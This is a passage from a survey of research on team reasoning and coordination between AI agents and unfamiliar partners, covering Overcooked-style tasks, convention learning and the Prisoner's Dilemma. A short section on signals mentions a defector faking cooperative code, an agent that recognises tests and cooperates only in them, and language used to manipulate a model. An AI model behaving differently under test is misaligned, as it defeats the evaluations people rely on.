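Surprisingly, preparing for the worst case also raised the average score. Villin and colleagues suggest that concentrating on difficult partners works like a curriculum and speeds up learning. Minimising regret may have done less well because it requires estimating the best possible score with every partner, and those estimates were rough. Each result comes from only three training runs.

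The method guarantees the agent a minimum score only with partners in the training set. Villin and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens gradually for partners that behave almost like those in the set, but the loss it must allow for grows with the square of the game's length. In a game of 400 steps with rewards of up to 20 a step, a difference of 0.01 in a partner's action probabilities means allowing for a loss of 16,000 points. The maximum score in such a game is 8,000, so the guarantee is uninformative there, and the evidence that the method works with new partners comes from the experiments.

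A designer who has some information about ω can be less cautious. Suppose that in Hi-Lo the designer knows how common team reasoners are but not what non-members do. If non-members choose High with probability *q*, High is the better plan for an agent sure of its own membership when ω is above (1 − 4*q*)/(3 − 4*q*). This threshold is highest, at 1/3, when non-members never choose High. So if more than a third of possible partners are circumspect team reasoners, and they know this too, the agent should play High whatever non-members do.

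## Inferring from a partner's actions what the team is doing

A circumspect team reasoner can learn from its partner's actions only if it knows what a member of the team would do. In Hi-Lo this is fairly easy, because one joint plan is clearly best. But two cooks can make a salad in several sensible orders, and hunters may see several animals equally worth chasing. An agent may then be sure that its partner is on the team and wants the same thing, but not know which plan the team is following.

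Some researchers have built agents that assume they and their partners are a team, and try to infer the team's goal or plan during the encounter. Like agents with a list of partner types, these agents often use Bayes' rule, but their hypotheses are about the whole group, including themselves.

### One imagined mind

*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a model called the Imagined We. It starts from an ideal team in which a single mind controls the members as if they were its limbs. The members would coordinate perfectly because the mind would know everything each of them knows. No such mind exists, so each member has to imagine it and act as if under its control.

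The imagined mind has beliefs, desires and intentions, which are about what *we* believe, want and intend. If only the goal is uncertain, an agent goes through these steps:

1. It lists the goals that "we" might have, such as each animal the group could hunt.
2. For each goal, it works out what the imagined mind would have every member do.
3. It compares these plans with what all the members have done so far, itself included, and raises the probability of the goals that explain those actions well.
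4. It takes a likely goal and does its own part in pursuing it.

The third step is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | everyone's actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(everyone's actions | goal)

The Imagined We is a model from cognitive science. It is close to Gold and Sugden's schema, though this comparison is an interpretation. An agent using the schema reasons from a known objective to an action, while one using the Imagined We also infers the group's objective from its actions.

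Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after the same one, and there is one stag to the left and one to the right. Each hunter starts out thinking the team is equally likely to be after either stag, and assumes that a hunter steps towards the team's stag 80 per cent of the time. If both step left, the probability that the team is after the left stag rises to 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 94 per cent. If they step in different directions, it stays at 50 per cent, and they choose at random again. Their random steps match half the time, so they usually agree on a stag quickly.

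They converge because they do the same calculation with the same evidence. Only information that all the members share goes into the imagined mind, and a hunter's own step counts for as much as its partner's. But Stacy and colleagues point out that each member may imagine a slightly different "we". Suppose the first hunter starts out 90 per cent sure that the team is after the left stag, perhaps because it has a better view of that one, and the second is 90 per cent sure that it's the right stag. If each acts on its own belief, one steps left and the other steps right. The evidence cancels out again, so each stays as sure as it was and treats the other's steps as mistakes, and they keep walking apart until the hunt ends.

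A little randomness helps the hunters coordinate. If each hunter chooses a stag with the probability it assigns to that stag, they step in the same direction 18 per cent of the time. If both step left once, the probability the second hunter assigns to the left stag rises from 10 to 64 per cent.

### Hunting with people

In *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2025) compared the model with hunters trained by shared-reward learning in a video game where several hunters have to corner their prey together. Human teams and Imagined We teams kept to one prey and hunted well regardless of the number and speed of the prey, but the shared-reward hunters did not. In one recorded game with four prey, each of the three shared-reward hunters chased a different one, and they caught nothing.

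Teams that mixed humans with Imagined We hunters hunted about as well as all-human teams, and people found the experience similar. When Tang and colleagues replaced more of the humans with shared-reward hunters, both performance and the experience got worse. This is good evidence that people can work with an agent that reasons about "us", but Tang and colleagues tested only one model of shared-reward learning, and a different training method might produce hunters that commit better.

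Recorded games also show the imagined versions diverging. In one, an Imagined We hunter was chasing the same prey as a human, but switched to another just as a second human joined the chase. It later switched back, and all three ended up chasing the same prey. In another game, two humans were chasing one prey while a shared-reward hunter always pursued a different one. One of the humans eventually gave up the chase, and all three hunters went separate ways. These recordings are selected examples, so they don't show how often either pattern occurs.

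The model assumes that the partner is on the team, which in circumspect team reasoning means setting ω to 1. If the partner is an animal lover walking away from the hunt, the agent still treats those steps as evidence about which stag the team wants.

### Dividing up the cooking

Agreeing on the goal mostly settles what to do next in a stag hunt, but cooks who agree to make a salad still have to decide who chops the tomato. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for this problem, called Bayesian Delegation, and tests it in kitchens inspired by Overcooked, where agents can't communicate and have never trained together.

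The agent considers every way of assigning the available sub-tasks to the cooks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, there are four possible assignments, because the cooks can split the sub-tasks in two ways or work together on either one. An assignment starts with a higher probability if the cooks could complete it quickly. The agent then watches what everyone does, and raises the probability of an assignment when the cooks' actions are useful steps towards the sub-tasks it gives them. As in the Imagined We, the agent interprets its own past actions as an outside observer would, ignoring what it privately intended.

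At each step the agent acts on the most probable assignment. If the cooks have different sub-tasks, it predicts the other's movements and chooses its best response. If they share one, it plans as if a central planner controlled both of them, works out the best joint plan and does its part. This planner is much like the fictitious coordinator that Nayyar and colleagues use in control engineering. The agent therefore switches between team reasoning and best-response reasoning depending on what it thinks the team is doing.

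Wang and colleagues compared it with four simpler agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table gives the average number of steps needed to finish the dish, with a limit of 100. The greedy agent does whichever sub-task it can finish soonest and ignores its partner's plans.

| Agent | Two of the same kind | Three of the same kind | Paired with a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian Delegation** | 35.3 | 34.5 | 58.9 |
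| **Starts with all assignments equally likely** | 50.4 | 56.8 | 60.7 |
| **Never updates its beliefs** | 37.6 | 41.3 | 63.3 |
| **Never shares a sub-task** | 71.6 | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| **Greedy** | 71.1 | 75.9 | 71.1 |

With two cooks of the same kind, the agent that never updates its beliefs was only slightly slower than Bayesian Delegation. Sensible starting beliefs and the ability to share a sub-task account for most of Bayesian Delegation's advantage in that setting. Watching the others mattered more with three cooks and in kitchens where neither cook could do everything alone. In those kitchens, agents that didn't learn could get stuck when one held a plate and the other held lettuce, because a cook can carry only one object and one of them had to put theirs down. Bayesian Delegation agents escaped because one would yield if that brought the pair closer to finishing a sub-task.

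The advantage with unfamiliar partners is smaller than the first two columns suggest. Bayesian Delegation needed an average of 48.3 steps with partners of the other four kinds, and the agent that started with all assignments equally likely needed 48.8. Wang and colleagues had written all the partner programs for the same set of sub-tasks. None of the agents cooked with a human, but 45 people watched short scenes and judged what each cook was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the four alternatives did.

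Wang and colleagues also report that their agent can't tell when it has done its part of a joint sub-task. Suppose one cook has to pass ingredients over a counter so that the other can chop them. Once the lettuce is on the counter, the first cook has done its part and should start on something else. The agent doesn't recognize this because it represents chopping the lettuce as something the two do together until it is finished. A joint plan specifies what each member should do, but an agent also needs to know when its own share is done.

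### Using what the partner says

If a hunter can call out "left", the two imagined versions can converge at once. A few words are harder to interpret when they fit several plans. Stacy and colleagues simulated a pair in which only the first player knows which of up to nine items the pair should reach. The first player can walk to an item or name one feature, such as "red". Reaching the right item earns 8 points, and each step subtracts 1.

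Suppose there are two red items, one beside each player, and the first player asks for help with "red". The second player can reason that if "we" wanted the item beside the first player, the first player would have walked to it, so "red" must mean the other one. With nine items, pairs using this reasoning earned 71.5 per cent of the maximum possible. Pairs using a model based only on who was better placed to reach each item earned 19.4 per cent, and pairs using one that interpreted the words without regard to the division of labour earned 3.7 per cent. These figures cover only the trials where asking for help was the best choice. Both players also always used the same model, so a stranger who talks differently might be much harder to understand.

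*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to ordinary sentences. In its game, a human wants one of four gems, and a robot can help by fetching keys and unlocking doors. The human might say "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The model treats the two as a single group agent with one goal and one joint plan. For each gem, it finds the best joint plan and identifies the robot's important actions, such as unlocking a door. A language model, GPT-3, then estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to use those words. The model multiplies this by the probability of the pair's movements to get the probability that the human wants that gem.

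For example, if two of the four gems are behind the blue door, each might have a 50 per cent chance of being the goal after the request. If the human then takes a step that is three times as likely when heading for the first gem as for the second, the first gem's probability rises to 75 per cent.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge the oddity that a mind has no reason to give itself instructions. They accept this as a simplification because the alternative is to model what the human believes about the robot's beliefs about the goal, and so on. The simplification does little harm in their tests. Over 20 scenarios, the model's guesses had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human observers, and both identified the gem more quickly when there were instructions. But the model and the observers only watched. An assistant that acted on its guesses would also change what the human did next, which this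 experiment doesn't cover.

### Two followers or two leaders

The two hunters who walked apart were both, in effect, leading, because each treated its own steps as evidence, and this cancelled out the evidence from its partner's steps. An obvious fix is for each hunter to ignore its own steps and learn only from its partner's.

This makes things worse in a different way. The first hunter starts with a 90 per cent probability on the left stag. After seeing its partner step right twice, it lowers this to 36 per cent, so it turns right. Meanwhile, the second hunter has seen the first step left twice, so it turns left. Each now sees the other going the opposite way again and turns back at the next step. They keep swapping sides indefinitely, although both are trying to cooperate.

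If only one of the hunters ignores its own steps, both go the same way from the third step on. So the pair needs a leader and a follower, or at least needs one hunter to adapt more slowly than the other. But two strangers running the same program have no more basis for choosing a leader than for choosing a stag. If followers can wait, they can also fail by each holding back until the other commits.

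Leading is less risky when one plan is clearly best. If the left stag is twice the size of the right one and both hunters know it, two leaders will both go left, as two team reasoners both choose High in Hi-Lo. Leaders clash when they rank the plans differently, as the agents with different team models did, or when the plans tie.

### Finding out whether the partner will follow

Agents trained in the usual way to work with strangers, as in Fictitious Co-Play, learn to follow their partners. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that such an agent has never trained with a partner that could adapt, so it goes along with its partner's convention even if both of them could use a better one.

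ConventionPlay first trains many pairs of agents by self-play and groups them into conventions by how well they score with each other. It then trains a set of adaptive partners, each of which learns to follow some of the conventions but not all. Finally, it trains the main agent with both fixed and adaptive partners. The agent can't tell at first which kind it has met, so to do well it has to try a better convention, see whether the partner follows, and adopt the partner's convention if not.

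Whether a test like this is worthwhile depends on how long the partnership will last. Suppose the partner's present convention earns 1 point a round and a better one would earn 2, but the pair earns nothing during the three rounds spent trying the better one. In a game of 20 rounds, the pair gets 34 points if the partner switches and 17 if it doesn't, compared with 20 for keeping the present convention throughout. The test is worthwhile if the chance that the partner will switch is above 3/17, or about 18 per cent. In a game of five rounds, it isn't worthwhile even if the partner is certain to switch.

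Sriraman and colleagues tested the agents in three tasks where every convention had a different value. In the first, two players choose among eight actions for 20 rounds and score only when they match. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, they build an object together by one of five manufacturing methods, and changing tools takes time. Scores are percentages of the range possible in each task, but the agents can't reach 100 because many partners don't know the best convention.

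| Task | Fixed partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching actions** | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| **Meeting at a landmark** | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| **Manufacturing** | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The ConventionPlay figures are for the version that sorts conventions by clustering. Its adaptive test partners were made the same way as its training partners, which gives it some advantage. With hand-written adaptive partners, it still scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play in all three tasks, but only by 17.2 to 14.9 in the matching game.

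ConventionPlay agents lose little by testing a stubborn partner. When a fixed partner always played the worst action in the matching game, they held out for three to six rounds before giving in, while most other agents gave in within three. The largest loss came in a version of the manufacturing task where some methods were equally valuable. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners in that version, compared with 81.3 for the best alternative.

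The standstill between two followers also occurred in the manufacturing task. Agents trained in other ways often kept making noncommittal moves with an adaptive partner, each waiting for the other to choose a method. ConventionPlay agents avoid this because they are willing to choose first.

Sriraman and colleagues did not test ConventionPlay with another agent that would also go first. Two ConventionPlay agents would probably do well if they tried the same best convention, but when several conventions tie for best, they might hold out for different ones. The researchers also tested no human partners, and they used their knowledge of each task to set the number of conventions.

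### Watching what the partner attends to

A hunter could avoid many wasted steps by noticing which stag its partner was looking at. In work by Benintendi and colleagues, agents used this kind of cue to agree on one of five equally good cards. With the method, called MATE, each agent sees what its partner attended to one step earlier and learns to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next.

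Both agents adapt here, yet they don't keep swapping cards, probably because each can spread its attention over several cards and shift it gradually. When one agent attends slightly more to one card, its partner can see this, and the two build on it over the seven steps before they choose.

Benintendi and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. Agents from separate runs did no better than chance if they couldn't see each other's attention, weren't trained to focus on relevant objects, or trained without Other-Play. Making attention visible doesn't by itself give it a meaning that strangers share. Without Other-Play, the agents scored perfectly with their own training partners, so they had evidently gone back to a private convention.

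They also tried two harder tasks. In one, two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples, and both had to be at an apple to pick it up. Agents from separate runs averaged 0.446 with MATE and 0.229 with standard training, and MATE's self-play score was only slightly higher, at 0.460. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe, these were the cross-play scores:

| Training method | Score with partners from other runs |
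|---|---|
| **MATE** | 132.2 |
| **High entropy** | 125.3 |
| **Other-Play** | 116.8 |
| **Standard training** | 104.2 |

The lead over high-entropy training is within the uncertainty of the results. MATE had limited scope in this kitchen because the cooks' fields of view overlapped for only 262 of 400 steps, and then only in a small area. All the partners in these tests were other agents trained with MATE, so they produced the signal and could use it. A person's gaze might serve the same purpose, but Benintendi and colleagues leave that question open.

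### Steering towards a better way of working

ConventionPlay agents learn to lead because leading happens to earn them more reward. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, reward leading directly. Their method, influence-based team steering, first trains five different teams in Overcooked. An agent on one of these teams earns a bonus when its action makes a teammate more likely to take an important action within the next four steps, such as picking up an onion the agent has just put down.

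A second neural network then learns to judge, from the last 20 steps of a game, how much the play resembles each of the five teams. Call the probability it gives to team m p(m), and let S(m) be that team's usual score on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated quality of the present teamwork is

Q = Σ p(m) S(m)

Finally, the method trains an agent with partners from the five teams and gives it a bonus whenever Q rises over ten steps. Suppose there are just two teams, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the play looks 40 per cent like the first team and 60 per cent like the second, Q is 0.54. If it looks 70 per cent like the first team ten steps later, Q is 0.72, and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.18 rise. The agent isn't penalised when Q falls, so if it gives way to its partner, it can lose only task reward.

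In one test, Sheng and Paleja paired the agent with GPT-5-mini, instructed to be agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. The agent averaged 186.9 points, compared with 158.6 for GAMMA, the best of the three other methods, and 110.6 for Fictitious Co-Play.

Thirty people then played three layouts. Ten played alone with each agent, and the other twenty formed ten pairs, each joined by an agent as a third cook. In the Pipeline layout, where cooks must pass onions along a chain to make soup, people playing alone with the steering agent averaged 251.4 points, compared with 217.0 with an agent trained by MEP and 173.7 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination, teams of three did significantly better with the steering agent, scoring 479.1 compared with 435.1 and 423.0. The differences in the other four combinations of layout and team size were not statistically significant, which is not surprising with only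 ten people or pairs in each condition.

The steering agent always steers towards whatever resembles the best of its five teams. Its training partners had fixed policies, so it never practised with a partner who was trying to steer the team elsewhere. Sheng and Paleja also accept that the five teams may not include the ways of cooperating that people would prefer. In the three-cook games, participants trusted their human teammates more than any of the machines.

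## Assurance, signals and exploitation where interests conflict

In most of the tasks so far, a partner that let the agent down also hurt itself, just as a hunter who abandons the stag goes without meat too. But many strangers meet in mixed-motive games, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Suppose the agents of two delivery companies can send each other live reports of blocked roads. Both companies do better if both agents report than if neither does, but each company does best if its own agent reads the other's reports and sends none.

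The Prisoner's Dilemma that Gold and Sugden use has this structure, again with the average payoff as the team's objective:

| | Agent gets | Partner gets | Value to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Only the agent cooperates** | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Only the partner cooperates** | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Both defect** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The game theorist Ken Binmore argues that anyone who recommends cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma has made "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If the payoffs measure what the players want, each player gets more of it by defecting, whatever the other does. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs measure what each player wants as an individual, and that a player who thinks as a member of a team may want something else. An artificial agent's objective can also differ from its owner's payoffs, because the designer decides what the agent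 maximises, so the agent can reason correctly about the team and still lose its owner money.

### Cooperating on a probability

Circumspect team reasoning works here as it did in Hi-Lo, except that non-members now defect, because that is better for them individually. If members cooperate, the average value to the team is

8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω²

If members defect, the value is 6, so members should cooperate when ω is above 1/2. For an agent sure of its own membership, cooperating has a value of 8ω + 5(1 − ω), which is above 6 when ω is above 1/3.

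People may fall between these thresholds. Gold and Sugden report that 40 to 50 per cent of participants typically cooperate when they play the game once, anonymously and for money. If all those who cooperate are team reasoners, members would defect under a rule written for the whole population, while an agent sure of its own membership would cooperate.

If ω is 0.6, which is above both thresholds, cooperation by members raises the team's expected value only from 6 to 6.24. A cooperating member expects 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, which is 1.2 less than if everyone defected. A non-member, who defects, expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, which is 2.4 more. Members gain only when 8ω is more than 6, so ω must be above 3/4. When ω is between 1/2 and 3/4, cooperation raises the team's expected value but leaves the members who cooperate worse off.

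The agent is even easier to exploit if one-sided cooperation is better for the group than none. Suppose mutual defection gives each player 4 instead of 6. If only the agent cooperates, the team's value is still 5, which now exceeds 4. Gold and Sugden show that a circumspect team reasoner should then cooperate even if it is almost certain that its partner is a free rider. If the partner does defect, the agent's owner gets 0 instead of 4, and the partner's owner gets 10.

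The agent has made no mistake according to the team's objective. Donald Regan's moral version of the theory deliberately accepts this result because it aims at the good of everyone, including those who don't cooperate. That might suit an agent that a charity runs for the public, but a delivery company would probably switch off an agent that behaved this way.

### Waiting for assurance

Sugden's version avoids this result. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, explains that Bacharach accepted in principle that a group's objective could leave some members worse off, and thought that group identification could explain why people die for nationalist causes. Sugden instead wants to explain how people cooperate for mutual advantage. On his account, nobody should end up worse off by reasoning as a team, and nobody should risk cooperating alone.

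Gold and Sugden call this mutually assured team reasoning. A member does their part of the best combination if these premises hold:

1. I am a member of the group.
2. I identify with the group and acknowledge its objective.
3. The members have reason to believe that the others do so too.
4. The members have reason to believe that the others endorse mutually assured team reasoning and act on it.
5. The members have reason to believe that one combination of actions is uniquely best for the objective.

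People have reason to believe something if they can infer it from things they accept as true, using rules they accept. The third and fourth premises are only about the other members, because an agent can't use "I will cooperate" as a premise while it is still deciding whether to do so.

The fourth premise refers to the form of reasoning it belongs to, but this does not make it circular. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that takes effect once a certain number of nations have ratified it. A nation is committed when it ratifies, but it doesn't have to do anything until enough others have ratified too. The condition isn't circular because anyone can check who has ratified the treaty before it takes effect.

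If both agents followed a rule such as "cooperate if the partner will cooperate", each would have to predict a choice that depended on its own, and the rule would allow both to cooperate or both to defect. The fourth premise avoids this problem because an agent can adopt mutually assured team reasoning, and show that it has, before it knows what its partner will do.

Assurance alone doesn't make anyone cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate can get 10 by defecting. In a stag hunt, a best-response reasoner with the same assurance would hunt the stag, because that is also best for itself. Gold therefore separates assurance from endorsement, the decision to reason as a team. A designer can build endorsement into an artificial agent, but assurance has to come from evidence about the partner.

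The schema doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A designer could require that cooperating not leave the owner worse off on average than mutual defection would. With the original payoffs, the partner's probability of cooperating must then be at least 3/4.

This caution can also prevent beneficial cooperation. Two agents that both endorse mutually assured team reasoning, but know nothing about each other, have no assurance. If they fall back on best-response reasoning, they defect and get 6 each instead of the 8 they would get by cooperating. Such an agent would also defect against a circumspect team reasoner, which may be ready to cooperate but has not endorsed the same form of reasoning.

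### Which signals a defector could copy

Gold and Sugden mention that assurance can come from a public commitment or from repeated experience, as when someone lives among people who regularly give directions to strangers. An artificial agent might also rely on signals that take substantial resources to send, or on an inspection of its partner's code or training. The easier any of these is for a defector to fake, the less assurance it provides.

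Suppose team reasoners cooperate only with partners that show a certain signal. Being believed raises a genuine team reasoner's payoff from 6 to 8 and a defector's from 6 to 10. In a single meeting, the defector would therefore give up more to show the signal, and if the signal required a larger sacrifice, genuine team reasoners would stop showing it first.

A defector can say "I will cooperate" as easily as a cooperator can. When two agents merely disagreed about who was on the team, each could believe the other's announced plan, because neither gained from a mismatch. Here, an agent that lies successfully earns 4 points. Friendly words could even do harm. Bacharach suggested in unpublished notes that an invitation like "Would you like to dance?" can lead the listener to see a situation as "ours". If a language model responded the same way to being called a teammate, a defector could use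 the word to exploit it.

A signal that reduces the sender's payoff works better if agents expect to meet repeatedly and never again believe a sender that has defected. Over five meetings, a team reasoner gains 10 from being believed, while an agent that defects at once gains 4. A signal that reduces the payoff by 7 would deter that defector but not the team reasoner. It also wouldn't deter a patient defector, which could gain 12 by cooperating four times and defecting in the last meeting.

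Agents could instead put down a deposit that they lose if they defect. This costs an honest agent nothing. If the deposit is more than 6, an agent does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, so even a selfish agent will cooperate. The deposit doesn't reveal whether an agent is a team reasoner, but its partner no longer needs to know. However, somebody has to hold the money and judge whether an agent defected. In the delivery example, it may be hard to tell whether a silent agent was hiding a blocked road or had not seen one.

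An agent's track record helps predict whether it will cooperate when interests conflict only if the record comes from games where they did. Noichl and Marx point out that in their simulated populations, cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma unambiguously identifies a team reasoner, but a good payoff in Hi-Lo is no evidence of one, because any player might have chosen High. By the same logic, an excellent record in Overcooked or Hanabi is no evidence that an agent will cooperate when it could gain by defecting.

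Outside such a simulation, even a record of cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas can mislead. A defector with a trusting partner gives up only 2 points each time it cooperates to build its reputation. If a later game has stakes twenty times as high, betraying the partner gains it an extra 40 points, more than the 20 it gave up by cooperating in ten earlier games. A record is also attached to a name, and a defector can come back under a new one. A company can also replace the model behind an agent and keep the agent's name.

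Inspection is probably the hardest to fake. A program could contain the rule "cooperate if the partner's program contains this rule", which is close to the treaty that Gold and Sugden describe. But a defector could include the text of the rule and never run it, or show one program and run another, so the agents need to verify which program is running. Reading the code also helps little if a neural network makes the decisions. An inspector could look at how its developers trained the network, or test it in many simulated dilemmas, but an agent that could recognise the tests might cooperate only in those.

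### Learning whether cooperation pays

An agent with no trustworthy signals can still learn from its own payoffs. Noichl and Marx placed 100 agents on a grid, where each played only with its direct neighbours. They played a mixture of Hi-Lo, stag hunts and Prisoner's Dilemmas, in proportions that varied between simulations. Some agents were circumspect team reasoners. The others, which Noichl and Marx call classical agents, defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chose at random, with fixed probabilities, in the other two games.

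The agents didn't know which neighbour they were playing in any round, so they couldn't reward or punish a particular one. Each team reasoner tried out different values of ω and kept those that had earned high payoffs in the last 12 rounds. It was looking for a value that led to good decisions, not an accurate estimate of the proportion of team reasoners around it. If cooperating kept earning low payoffs, it could settle on a low ω and stop cooperating, then try a higher value later.

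Team reasoners did well when the mixture contained many Hi-Lo games and stag hunts, because they coordinated where classical agents often failed to. Classical agents did better as Prisoner's Dilemmas became more common, because they could exploit cooperators by defecting, without risking exploitation themselves. Groups of neighbouring team reasoners could keep cooperating with one another even if one member dropped out.

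Noichl and Marx then let the individual reasoners learn ω too. These agents could work out what the team reasoners would do and choose what was best for themselves. They now acted exactly as team reasoners did in Hi-Lo and the stag hunt but still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the team reasoners' advantage disappeared.

As with human partners in Hi-Lo, these agents could coordinate just by predicting their partners' team reasoning. Where interests conflicted, the same predictions let them exploit the team reasoners.

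### When team reasoners can spread

Researchers have also used evolutionary models to study whether team reasoners would become more or less common if successful types multiplied. *Team Reasoning from an Evolutionary Perspective* (Ade and Roy, 2023) reports that their answers differ and are sometimes opposite. It sorts the models by what selection acts on, what counts as success for a team reasoner, which stage of decision-making the model covers and which games the players face.

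*The long-term viability of team reasoning* (Amadae and Lempert, 2015) models players who meet at random and play a single game, either Hi-Lo or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Team reasoners always choose High in Hi-Lo and always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Individual reasoners choose High with some fixed probability and always defect. Types that earn more than average become more common, and which type that is depends on the mix of games.

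In one numerical example, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2. In Hi-Lo, matching on High earns 1, matching on Low earns nothing and a mismatch costs 1. Individual reasoners choose High half the time. From Amadae and Lempert's formulas, the results depend on the share of games that are Hi-Lo:

| Share of Hi-Lo games | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| **Below 50%** | Individual reasoners take over |
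| **50% to 80%** | The result depends on which type is common at the start |
| **Above 80%** | Team reasoners take over |

When 60 per cent of the games are Hi-Lo, team reasoners take over if they start out as more than about 56 per cent of the population. Noichl and Marx cite Amadae and Lempert as showing that team reasoning dies out in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Amadae and Lempert's overall conclusion is more favourable because real life also includes other games.

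The favourable results depend on individual reasoners doing badly in Hi-Lo. Amadae and Lempert also consider a flexible reasoner, which reasons as a team in Hi-Lo and as an individual in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It beats the team reasoner unless switching lowers its payoff enough. Such a loss may be a reasonable defence of team reasoning in humans, who have limited attention, but it is a weak one for software, where switching may take only an extra line of code.

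Circumspect team reasoners do better than simple ones. They can always invade a population of individual reasoners if one-sided cooperation is worse for the pair than mutual defection. While circumspect team reasoners are rare, they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they lose nothing in that game, and they coordinate better in Hi-Lo. Once they become common, they start to cooperate, and individual reasoners may then gain ground by exploiting them. In one of Amadae and Lempert's examples, the population keeps oscillating around an even split between the two types.

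If one-sided cooperation is better for the pair than no cooperation, circumspect team reasoners always cooperate, even with a partner who is almost certain to free ride, as in Gold and Sugden's example. They then lose their protection against exploitation, and a population of individual reasoners can prevent them from spreading.

### What recognition is worth

*Shared intentions* (Newton, 2017) reaches a more optimistic result. In many kinds of game, players who can jointly choose their actions spread even when they start out very rare and are matched with others at random, conditions under which altruists would die out.

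Joint planners take over because they never do worse than individual reasoners. In the 2015 version of Newton's paper, they act together only if the group contains enough of them to make it worthwhile, and otherwise contribute nothing. In Gold and Sugden's Prisoner's Dilemma, two such players would get 8 each, and one that met any other kind of partner would defect and get 6. Individual reasoners would always get 6.

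With three or more players, some free riding survives. Suppose a project needs two contributors out of three, each contribution costs 1, and success gives all three players 2. In Newton's model, the population then settles at three joint planners for every free rider. A free rider benefits when both other players are joint planners, but joint planners are more likely to be in a successful group because each needs only one other.

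Newton acknowledges that, read as a theory of team reasoning, the model requires team reasoners to recognise each other. It therefore assumes the assurance that a real agent would have to get from signals. Newton also notes that recognition isn't always enough. If one hunter must chase the prey while the other waits in ambush, two hunters who know they can trust each other still have to work out who does what.

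Rusch (2017), in a different paper also called *Shared Intentions*, drops the assumption that collaborators recognise each other. Collaborators instead treat every partner as a fellow collaborator, so others can exploit them. They play randomly chosen games with two players and two actions, against cautious players who always avoid the worst possible payoff. If all twelve kinds of game are equally common, collaborators take over from the cautious players only when they make up more than two ninths of the population. If 40 per cent of the games are Prisoner's Dilemmas and four other kinds make up 10 per cent each, collaborators must make up more than five sixths of the population to take over.

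### The owner's interest and the population's

Noichl and Marx found that a higher share of team reasoners raised the average payoff of *all* agents, even in the simulation where individual reasoners could learn, as long as some of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas. A regulator choosing one design for every agent would therefore have good reason to choose team reasoners, but an owner choosing a single agent would not, because that agent could benefit from the others' cooperation and still defect.

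The design that spreads therefore depends on how people choose between them. Noichl and Marx expect individual reasoners to spread if selection rewards agents for earning more than those they play with. Team reasoners may spread if selection keeps every agent that reaches a certain payoff, because they help more agents reach it. Companies that copy whichever agent earned most last year resemble the first kind of selection, while a public service that keeps any agent performing well enough resembles the second. *On Evolutionary Game Theory and Team Reasoning* (Lempert, 2018) stresses that cultural evolution differs importantly from genetic evolution. The spread of software may differ from both.

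Reliable recognition would bring the owner's interest closer to the population's. Suppose a share *s* of agents use mutually assured team reasoning and always recognise each other, while the rest always defect. A team reasoner mistakes a defector for one of its own kind with probability *e*. With the original payoffs, team reasoners and defectors expect

team reasoner: 8s + 6(1 − s)(1 − e)

defector: 6 + 4es

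The team reasoner earns more if *e* is below *s*/(3 − *s*). If 60 per cent of agents are team reasoners, it must mistake fewer than a quarter of the defectors it meets for team reasoners. If only 10 per cent are, the limit is about 3 per cent, so the first owners to adopt the design need much better evidence about their partners than later adopters do.

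## Whether people treat an AI partner as a member of the team

Team reasoning with a human works only if the human also asks what "we" should do, and people may not include a machine in that "we". An artificial agent can sometimes inspect another agent's code before cooperating, but it can't check a person's reasoning this way. Someone who expects the agent to do its part but doesn't think of it as a teammate can easily exploit it.

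Researchers have studied this by having people play games for money with humans and with machines. Researchers can observe only the players' choices, and one choice usually fits several ways of reasoning, so comparing choices across different games is more informative. If the partner is going to cooperate, a selfish player does best to cooperate in a stag hunt but to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. People who trust a machine but don't see it as a teammate should therefore cooperate with it about as much as with a human in the stag hunt, but less than with a human in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

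### Where people exploit a machine

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found roughly this pattern in the United States in *Algorithm exploitation*. Participants played a game once, against either an anonymous human or an AI agent. The researchers told them that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans, and it cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 70 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other player gets nothing. Chicken is similar, but both players get nothing if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets 20. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets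 100 if both cooperate, a defector always gets 50, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

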